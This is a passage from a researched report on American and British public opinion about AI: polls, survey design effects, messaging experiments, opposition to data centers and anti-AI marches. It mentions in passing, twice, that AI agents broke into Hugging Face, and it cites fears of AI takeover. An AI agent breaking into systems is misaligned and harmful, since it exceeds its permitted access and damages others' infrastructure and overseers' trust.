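| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence or laziness 22%, harm to education and art 4% | Yes |
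| Information becomes less accurate | 18% | Hard to tell what is real 11%, misinformation 6%, AI's own mistakes 3% | Mostly |
| People may not control AI | 17% | AI taking over 9%, no control over AI 8% | Depends on the reason |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | Scams and hacking | Depends on the safeguards |
| Job loss | 9% | | Yes |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven 6%, companies 2%, the data 1% | Mostly not |
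| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy and security 3%, safety 2% | Depends: leaks or deliberate collection |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | | Yes |
| Inequality | 2% | | Yes |
| Dealing with AI without knowing it | 2% | | Yes |

Another 16% gave no answer. Few people's complaints were clearly about how AI behaves. At most 18% mentioned its mistakes, called it unproven or feared that it would take over, while 22% said it makes people dependent or lazy. Much of the worry about false information would also remain if AI behaved better, because software that makes a convincing fake video on request is working as designed.

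Ownership comes up as rarely in these answers as it does on the pollsters' lists. Few people mentioned technology companies or inequality, and none of the categories covers training AI on people's work without permission. Some of the 4% who mentioned education and art may have had this in mind. The question was about risks "for society," which may also have discouraged people from mentioning a grievance they associate with one profession.

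Answers in the same category can express different worries. One man whose answer illustrates the worry about control wrote that society will be too slow to regulate AI, which is a complaint about how quickly government acts. Others were thinking of machines that turn on people. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that a notable share of the open-ended answers mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

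Job loss is more prominent in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, a survey of 1,741 voters from February 2026. The firm asked voters how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered mentioned job loss or economic displacement. The next most common themes were the erosion of truth and the decline of human skills. Dozens of people, disproportionately younger women, mentioned water, energy or data centers.

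The two surveys differ partly because people are more likely to mention work when asked about change than when asked about risk. Change Research also counted answers about wealth concentrating among the technology's owners under the same theme as answers about work, so the theme combines objections to AI's deployment with objections to its ownership.

When the firm asked how people use AI today, many raised a different complaint, that companies force it on them, particularly through search engines and built-in features they can't turn off. Even an error-free search engine would not resolve this complaint, because they would still have no choice about using AI. Many people also want more control when pollsters ask about it directly. In Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier.

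### Why a common worry may decide few votes

Some worries that dominate closed polls rarely come up in open answers. Only 3% of those who rated AI's risks high volunteered privacy or security, but 71% of adults expected AI to make personal information less secure when Pew asked about it the following February. Environmental harm drew 48% in Annenberg's closed question but 2% in the open answers. Dependence on AI was the most consistent worry across the two formats. It was the most common open answer, and in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 51% were highly concerned that using AI will leave people less able to manage without help.

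Part of the gap arises because people answering the open question had room to give a main reason, while people shown a list can agree with every item. The open question also went only to people who rated the risks high, so the 9% who named job loss are about 5% of all adults.

The rest of the gap reflects salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it counts in a decision. A voter may expect AI to destroy jobs and still choose a candidate because of rent or immigration. The voter would choose based on AI only if they ranked it above those issues and saw a difference between the candidates on it. A poll in which two-thirds of people fear job losses doesn't measure either of these conditions.

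Salience may also explain why warnings about extinction have moved so few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more readily over nearby harms, such as lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Greater concern after reading a message doesn't necessarily change how people vote.

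### Whether views follow the technology or its use

Americans' willingness to accept AI varies widely with the task. Pew Research Center asked how large a role AI should play in ten areas. Only 12% said it should play no role in forecasting the weather, and 13% said so for searching for financial crimes. The share saying AI should play no role rose to 47% for selecting jurors, 60% for decisions about governing the country and 73% for advising people about their faith in God.

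Education affects some of these answers much more than others. According to Pew Research Center, 85% of people with a postgraduate degree would give AI a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. But majorities at every level of education wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Learning more about what AI can do might make people more willing to accept it in medicine without making them more willing to let it judge romantic matches.

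Answers about rules for AI follow a different pattern. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report on a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Researchers vary the features at random so they can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

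Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

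The preference for safety was nearly the same in all three settings, which suggests that it applies to AI in general. Views on who should make the rules depended more on the use. People preferred governments to technology firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. They favored international rules most strongly for warfare. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

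The experiment compared ways of regulating AI, so it can't show whether people would accept a particular use at all. The safety option also offered protection "against AI harms" without naming any, so someone who chose it for policing might have wanted fewer false matches or fewer cameras.

### List order, agreement and low knowledge

The same experiment shows that the order of options can strongly affect answers. People chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the second. Being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as promising safety did. Lundgren and Tallberg put each feature first and second equally often, so the effect cancels out of their results. Pew rotates its answer options for the same reason, but a poll that always lists job loss first would leave any order effect in its results.

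Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. The preference for government rules was about four points stronger when a setting came second than when it came first.

Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. When the researchers asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, the average answer was 5.3 on a seven-point scale. People rated even the less popular proposals above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as broad support for regulation, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute to the way people use rating scales. A forced choice between two proposals avoids the problem because respondents can't agree with both.

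Some respondents barely read the questions. To check for this, the researchers included a question that appeared to be about news sources, but its text told people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok." About 39% failed, including 44% of American respondents. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers seem to have made the measured preferences look weaker without reversing them.

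Lack of knowledge affects answers most when pollsters ask about particular companies or policies. In February 2026, 63% of the voters in Change Research's survey had never heard of Anthropic, and 68% had never heard of its chatbot, Claude. Asking these people whether Anthropic is developing AI responsibly would mostly measure their view of AI companies in general. A "not sure" option helps reveal these gaps in knowledge. Between 13% and 19% of people chose it for each of the ten tasks Pew listed, and without it many of them would have had to give a definite answer.

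### What reading about AI's dangers changes

Critics often complain that describing AI in humanlike terms, such as saying a model "thinks," misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect on 815 Americans. Most read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without humanlike wording. Another 97 read excerpts about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

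The researchers used Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and AI's effect on society, the evidence favored the view that humanlike wording makes no difference. The evidence on the remaining measure was inconclusive.

After reading the excerpts about danger, people saw AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). These figures measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. The readers' views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly moved. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers measured opinions only once after the reading, so the effect may have faded soon afterward.

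Warnings about AI catastrophe might crowd out concern about harms that already exist. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

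The headlines about human survival raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. Only the second experiment, which included 1,500 people in Britain, showed any sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the ratings were an estimated 0.11 points higher.

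In all groups of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones. The experiments took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so opinions may have shifted since. Rating scales also let people report worry about every harm at once. Legislators have limited time, so talk of extinction could still affect which bills they take up even if it doesn't reduce the public's other worries.

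### Accuracy against human review, purpose and ownership

Some questions come close to the counterfactual test by describing a good result before revealing that AI produced it. When Pew Research Center asked people to imagine a song they really liked, 38% said they would like it less if they found out AI had made it. The share was 49% for a painting. If they learned that AI had written a candidate's speech they liked, 71% would think less of the candidate. If they learned that a helpful customer service chat had been with AI, 41% would feel worse about the experience and 53% wouldn't mind.

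The song and the painting best isolate the reaction to AI authorship, because discovering who made them doesn't change how they sound or look. With the news article, some of the 56% who would feel less confident in what they had learned may suspect that AI gets facts wrong. In every case people find out late, so part of the reaction may be annoyance that nobody told them.

Trade-off questions can also presuppose that the technology works well. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 53% of Britons would accept less privacy in public spaces if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24% put privacy first. Both options presuppose that the cameras help, so neither suits someone who doubts that they do.

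*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports an American experiment that asked 987 people whether AI or a public servant should decide welfare claims. Depending on the scenario, the AI was one to six weeks faster and wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Among those who answered from their own point of view, each week saved made up for about 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. People were clearly willing to weigh speed against accuracy, but the experiment varied only those two things, so it could not detect objections to who runs the system or why.

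In Britain, *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) varied many of these features together by asking people to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The sample was 2,143 people, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. People found a system more acceptable if it was more accurate, allowed appeals, was more transparent, cost less, did not share people's data and did not involve private companies. The experiment shows that people objected to a company's role or to data sharing separately from the system's error rate.

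More human involvement usually helped as well, but it did little to reduce people's objections to inaccurate or privately built systems. For parking permits, people preferred less human input when officials had wide discretion, possibly because they trusted a consistent rule more than an official's judgment.

The result in health care is similar but less clear-cut. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six features. They estimated the gap in preference between the most and least popular versions of each feature, then calculated each gap as a share of all six combined. Whether a doctor or the AI bears responsibility accounted for 31.5%, whether anyone can explain the AI's suggestions for 27.7%, testing for discrimination for 15.9%, and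 the quality of the suggestions for about 9%.

Quality scored low partly because the imaginary systems were all at least as good as a doctor. If some had been much worse, quality would probably have had a wider range and therefore a larger share. The result suggests that once AI matches a doctor, people care more about who answers for its decisions than about further gains in quality. But not all their other demands concern institutions, since developers could make a model easier to explain. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Danish experiment with a similar design, found that the same three features mattered most.

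People may accept a technology for some purposes and not others, even when they have reason to doubt it. In three American studies reported in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (2024), people were generally comfortable with the government using face recognition to investigate serious crimes or secure airports, but often not with its casual use in public spaces. Support for the crime and airport uses stayed strong after people read negative information about the technology's accuracy.

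In a survey for the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accuracy was the top priority for regulating police face recognition, chosen by 53% of respondents, ahead of police training (35%) and freedom from bias (33%). Most respondents (81%) also wanted officers to check the matches.

People can also distinguish a product from the company that makes it. In the February 2026 survey, Change Research found that 23% of voters viewed ChatGPT favorably and 34% unfavorably, compared with 15% and 46% for OpenAI. Better answers from ChatGPT might improve opinions of the product but do little for opinions of OpenAI.

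When a question allows it, many people distinguish a model from its owner and its use, and they care about all three. We can learn much less about consent from the experiments. Horvath and colleagues varied whether a system shared people's data, but none of these conjoint studies varied whether a system's developer had permission to train on people's work.

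## Disputes over data centers

Data centers give people who dislike AI a rare say in its development, because building one usually requires local approval. They house the computers that train and run AI models, along with many other online services. They cover large areas of land and need a lot of electricity, and often water for cooling. More than 4,000 operate in the United States, and companies are planning or building another 3,000, according to the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, an organization that records protests and political violence.

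### Polls on local construction

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 would oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to local nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that only 49% of respondents opposed local data centers in almost the same weeks as Gallup's poll. Annenberg offered a middle answer, which a quarter of respondents chose in its summer round, and Gallup's published answers don't include one. This probably explains part of the gap. Gallup also told respondents that the data center would support AI, which may have added opposition from people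 who mainly dislike AI.

The levels are therefore hard to compare, but several pollsters have repeated their own questions and found steep rises. In its *Poll* (2026), Politico asks about data centers within three miles of people's homes. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports results from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Gizmodo and TechRadar (2026) describe several surveys by Heatmap Pro.

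| Pollster | Where the data center would be | Opposed at first | Opposed most recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, reported by Gizmodo and TechRadar | Near home | 42% (September 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Navigator, reported by Boudreau | Local community | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September 2026) |
| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Local area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

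Early support for data centers was shallow. When Politico's first poll of 2026 appeared, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) could still report that data centers weren't unpopular nationwide. But support fell once the poll mentioned a higher power bill. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, told E&E News that such a quick drop shows how fragile support is. Most people had probably not thought much about data centers in January, and what they heard over the following months was largely negative.

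Navigator asks about AI and data centers separately. In September, 51% viewed AI unfavorably and 58% viewed data centers unfavorably. The difference is larger in some groups. Among rural Americans, 37% viewed AI favorably and 24% viewed data centers favorably, so at least 13% had a favorable view of AI but not of data centers. Half of the people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 viewed AI favorably, but 53% of Republicans viewed data centers unfavorably.

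People who oppose data centers give mostly local reasons. In April, Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, including traffic and better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

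Financial concerns rank higher when pollsters supply a list of answers. Navigator's respondents chose energy use and utility costs most often (44%), followed by water scarcity (38%), while 24% chose secrecy and residents' lack of a say. Fortune (2026) reports that in a Milltown Partners poll of 6,872 registered voters, 67% cited rising energy bills and 59% said the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. The second is an objection about ownership. However, the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that, in polling by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, many people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices.

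### Protests and canceled projects

ACLED counted close to 75 demonstrations against data center construction in the first four months of 2026, more than 40% of them in April. April's total roughly matched the number of demonstrations against President Trump that month, but was only about one in 25 of the 789 demonstrations ACLED recorded in the country. Each demonstration counts once, whether it draws a dozen people or hundreds.

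Also in April, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Gibson was home but was not hurt.

On July 18, opponents of data centers held coordinated protests in at least 142 places, according to CoStar News (2026). That is nearly twice ACLED's count for January through April, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because ACLED kept a running tally of separate events, while July 18 was a planned national day of action. CoStar News puts total attendance in the thousands, and even 10,000 people would average only about 70 per place.

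The protests reached 42 states, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. Organizers demanded local control over data center projects, and some rejected moratoriums, or temporary halts to construction. These positions are consistent because a statewide halt would also bind a town that wanted a data center. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of the activist group Humans First, compared the effort to the early Tea Party movement of 2009 but called the anger nonpartisan. The protests were narrower in focus than the marches that list data centers among several demands about AI.

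Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. That roughly equals its figure for all of 2025. Over the same three months, Data Center Watch's count of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, across 49 states, according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the AI research company 10a Labs maintains Data Center Watch. The company also does red-teaming, or attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

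The $130 billion total combines delayed and canceled projects, which makes the effect of protest hard to judge. A project that met protests might have stalled anyway, because large projects also wait for permits, financing and connections to the power grid. It might also go ahead at full size a few months later, although the total already includes its whole value. Heatmap News used a stricter standard and found 20 projects that companies canceled in the same quarter because of opposition from local officials, which was still double the previous quarterly record.

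Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) argues that cancellations have increased partly because developers are proposing more data centers. It cites the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, which counted 2,788 planned data centers. The 20 cancellations Heatmap counted would be less than 1% of that total, and the 75 disrupted projects Data Center Watch counted would be just under 3%.

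A project that local people challenge has roughly a 50% chance of cancellation, according to Spotlight PA (2026). This is consistent with the low overall cancellation rate if most proposals meet little organized resistance. The 50% figure may be too high, because researchers are more likely to notice a dispute once it has grown large enough to threaten the project.

### What residents say at public meetings

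The largest collection of residents' own words is American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* (2026), which gathers 10,202 public comments made in 2026 at 906 local government meetings in 48 states and links each one to the video. It draws on the work of Prophecy Gov, which has data on more than 300,000 local council meetings. Opponents made 90.5% of the comments and supporters 7%, and the rest were questions. In 73% of the meetings, nobody spoke in favor. Opposition was about equally high in counties that voted Democratic in 2024 and in those that voted Republican.

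About four in five comments did not mention AI. Speakers most often raised water use (36%), quality of life (34%) and lack of transparency (33%). They named Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft more than four times as often as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which suggests that many see the dispute as one with a large company that wants to build nearby. Union workers were the only group that mostly supported data centers, with 79% of their 183 comments in favor.

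Public comments don't always match public sentiment, according to the site. Opponents have more reason to attend a hearing than people who don't mind the project, which helps explain why 90.5% of comments were hostile while opposition in polls was between 50% and 75%. A study cited in Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* found that people who spoke at public hearings in 115 California cities were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than average.

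Data center opponents' silence about AI is weaker evidence of indifference to it than it seems, because a zoning board can act on noise and water but not on AI itself. An opponent who hates the technology will probably have more success raising concerns about local wells.

Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) reached similar results with a more fully documented method in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*. They searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local meetings from 2007 to 2026 and found 1,707 that discussed data centers. The share of meetings discussing them rose from under 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% since March 2026. Discussion of casinos and drug treatment clinics stayed roughly flat, and discussion of sports arenas rose only slightly. The comparison doesn't adjust for how many of each kind of project developers proposed, so it can't show that a single data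 center provokes more anger than a single casino.

The researchers split the discussions into about 10,000 blocks of ten sentences and classified 128 by hand. They gave these to an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as examples and had it classify the rest. On the 128 blocks, the model matched the researchers' judgment of tone 76% of the time and mistook opposition for support in only three of 50 cases. But because it had seen these blocks as examples, it may have been less accurate on the others.

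Positive comments about data centers outweighed negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative comments led by about 60 points when most speakers were members of the public. Land use, electricity and infrastructure were among the most common topics, while noise and traffic came up less often. The researchers gave the model no category for objections to AI itself, so the study couldn't measure how common those were.

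Technology companies have begun to study these meetings too. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Tech firms monitor city council meetings to track data center sentiment* that the startup Hamlet scrapes governments' video recordings and tags comments as friendly or hostile to a possible project.

### Removed officials, moratoriums and the midterms

When local officials approve a data center over residents' objections, residents can try to remove them from office. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voted out all four incumbents on the city council after it approved a $6 billion data center. The surrounding county had voted heavily Republican in 2024, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). By early October, residents around the country had started 42 recall efforts against 80 local officials over data centers, according to Planetizen.

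State governments moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, and an override attempt failed. Mills cited a problem with an exemption that affected a $550 million redevelopment of a former industrial site in the town of Jay, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The veto is therefore weak evidence that she opposed moratoriums in principle. She later signed a law that bars data centers from state business development programs.

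New York then adopted a one-year moratorium on new projects, the first to cover a whole state. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, announced a halt until regulators could audit all projects. Pennsylvania's executive order of August 18 instead requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and win local approval before the state issues permits.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose to limit data centers in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, and bans on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts in four others.

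A ballot avoids some weaknesses of a hearing because each voter counts once and people who would never speak in public can still take part. About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on large data centers, a result that a few loud opponents could not have produced. But the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. By a September count, 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, which require organized opponents. Voters also decided only whether to restrict construction and did not have to give a reason.

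The races for higher office are harder to interpret. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, unseated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won the Senate race and Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race after campaigning on the issue, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Democrats ran almost 80% of the 579 campaign ads that mentioned data centers in the closest federal and governors' races, and nearly all the ads were negative.

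Democrats did well generally in the election, so their candidates might have won without mentioning data centers. Less than two weeks before the vote, 46% of Americans told Politico they didn't know where their House candidate stood on the issue. In September, only 16% told Navigator that AI should be a priority for the president and Congress, compared with 60% for inflation and the cost of living. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) nevertheless treats the election results as a revolt against technology billionaires.

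### What the industry replies

Developers promise tax revenue and jobs. In Matthews, North Carolina, a proposed data center would have funded half the city's budget, according to Fortune (2026). The developers withdrew it after Mayor John Higdon warned them that the council would reject it unanimously. Higdon said messages from residents ran "999 to one against."

President Trump has urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" and says that unpopular projects become popular once there is a financial deal. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* offers some support for this. It asked people what one-time tax rebate would win their support for a local data center, and the median answer among those who didn't already support one was $10,000. Paying that rebate in a county of median size would cost $240 million. The amount people name in a survey may differ from what they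 would accept if a company made a real offer.

Many residents doubt that the promised benefits will arrive. At the meetings covered by American Sentiment, 14% of comments were about limited community benefits and 13% were about too few jobs. The tax argument is weaker where states waive the taxes. Ruddock cites a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told her that rural voters resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centers received billions.

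The industry's defenders have a stronger case on water, because public fears may exceed actual use. Reason compares a data center's water consumption with that of an office building, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have announced ways to reduce it. GatherGov (2026), which analyzed 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers at local meetings, considers the fears real but finds that the stories people cite change as they spread. If water use is much lower than residents believe, the most common complaint at hearings is partly mistaken. But figures for typical use won't settle disputes where water is already short. In New Mexico, for instance, PBS reports that people worry about dwindling supplies near Project Jupiter, a planned $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI.

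Concern about power bills has a stronger basis. A large data center can require new substations and transmission lines. On the grid run by PJM in the eastern United States, all customers have often shared those costs, according to TechSpot. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect ratepayers, and in March the White House secured voluntary promises from technology companies to build or supply their own power. Measures like these could address the complaint about bills without stopping construction, while changes to AI models would not affect it.

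OpenAI reported in June 2026 that foreign actors had tried to influence the debate over data centers. Such campaigns may affect what residents read online, but opposition this broad has to come mainly from the residents themselves, because foreign accounts can't vote in Ohio or speak in person at a council meeting.

### Ordinary local opposition or a vote on AI

People may oppose data centers for the same reasons they would oppose any large, noisy facility nearby. Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed the polls, concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition more than distrust of AI does, according to TechSpot. The history of northern Virginia supports this view. Elena Schlossberg has campaigned against data centers there for about a decade, since well before the AI boom, according to Fortune (2025).

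Annenberg's surveys mostly don't support the other explanation, that residents oppose data centers because they object to AI and can't vote on it. If it were right, opposition to data centers would follow people's opinion of AI. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. Non-users of AI were still more pessimistic than heavy users about that effect, but almost as many heavy users (60%) as non-users (64%) opposed a local data center.

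Support for a national ban is also much lower than local opposition. In the month that 71% told Gallup they would oppose a data center in their area, a YouGov survey for Caltech (2026) found that 35% supported a national ban, 20% opposed one and 45% were unsure. Someone who mainly wanted to stop AI would have good reason to support a national ban.

Some findings are harder to explain as ordinary local opposition. Data centers are less welcome than nuclear plants, though nuclear plants supply electricity, while data centers compete with residents for it. In Annenberg's summer survey, opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%. This group has also turned most sharply against AI recently, and its members are less likely to own a home whose value they want to protect. But Gallup found no meaningful difference by age.

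Navigator's results are more compatible with a link between views of AI and opposition to data centers. Between December and September, the share with an unfavorable view of AI rose from 41% to 51%, and opposition to local data centers rose from 32% to 58%. Dislike of AI may have increased opposition to data centers, or the reverse. The two could also have risen separately during a year of bad publicity for the industry.

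The most direct evidence that opposition to data centers reflects concern about AI comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). In its June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% would keep out a data center that came with no rules specific to AI, compared with 38% if it came with AI safety rules. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its first question drew attention to their absence. Almost any concession might reduce opposition, so a better test would compare safety rules with an equally attractive offer, such as lower power bills.

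Many residents also object to how officials and companies make decisions about data centers. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a data center proposal called Project Tango first appeared among the routine items on the county commission's agenda. Residents demanded "the real information." In July 2026, after a meeting of more than 12 hours, commissioners rejected the project five to one. The project manager said the project had met every transparency requirement, but by October the public still didn't know which company would have used the building.

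The evidence suggests that people oppose data centers mostly for local reasons. They are angry about secrecy and about who pays, in addition to the usual complaints about noise and land. Much of this opposition is conditional. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, draws the same conclusion from earlier research, which found that acceptance depends on perceived costs, benefits and local circumstances. People who want AI development to slow down may still welcome bans on data centers, since limits on computing power are one proposed safety measure. But a company that one town turns away can build in another, which may satisfy a resident worried about the local water supply.

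## Marches, boycotts and what their organizers demand

Marches against AI companies or AI in general draw fewer people than the data center protests of July 18, which brought out thousands across the country. But they leave a clearer record of what organizers want, because marchers can demand anything, unlike speakers at a zoning hearing, and most organizers publish their case in advance.

### The record of protests

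PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people came to the group's first British protest, held in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. Jones reported at the time, in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, that around 20 people gathered in Parliament Square in February 2025.

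The crowd on February 28, 2026, was much larger, partly because PauseAI had joined with Pull The Plug, a new British campaign, and other groups. They marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's eyewitness report, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, estimates 300 people at the peak. Pull The Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterward.

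The writer Robin Sloan joined the Stop the AI Race march from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's headquarters in July and put the crowd in the "low hundreds" (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). Two later rallies in the city each drew about two dozen people. One was outside Dreamforce, a software conference, on September 17 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), and the other was at OpenAI's office on October 20 (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). The October rally was part of a walkout that the nonprofit Irreplaceable organized in 50 American cities and campuses. If every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the total would have been about 1,200.

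The crowd figures for the two most recent protests are the weakest. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives around 1,000 for a PauseAI rally on November 21 and "hundreds" for London's March Against the Machines on December 5. Mills doesn't say where the November rally took place or who counted the crowd. The Telugu-language article *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026) gives the same route for the December march, from the BBC to Downing Street, and describes the protest as huge without giving a number.

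| Date | Place | Organizer | Attendance | Main demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9, 2025 | London | PauseAI | About 20 | A temporary stop to advanced AI development | Jones |
| February 28, 2026 | London | PauseAI, Pull The Plug and others | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Company heads should back a pause in principle | Transformer |
| July 11, 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Low hundreds | Company heads should promise to pause if all major labs do | Sloan |
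| September 15, 2026 | London | PauseAI | No count | The government should stop firms from developing the next generation of AI | Foot |
| September 17, 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | An end to the AI race | Torrez |
| October 20, 2026 | San Francisco and other sites | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco | A freeze on AI development | KQED |
| November 21, 2026 | Not reported | PauseAI | About 1,000 | A formal moratorium on advanced AI | Mills |
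| December 5, 2026 | London | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Regulation and democratic oversight | Mills |

PauseAI's British branch thinks its protests are growing exponentially, and *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months. Starting from 300 people in late February, that trend predicts about 710 by November 21, so a rally of 1,000 would be ahead of it. But the February crowd included Pull The Plug's supporters, and the November rally may not have been in Britain. A trend based on a movement's largest protests also leaves out the smaller ones. In San Francisco, turnout fell after July even though AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Both of the later rallies were on weekdays, which may have reduced attendance.

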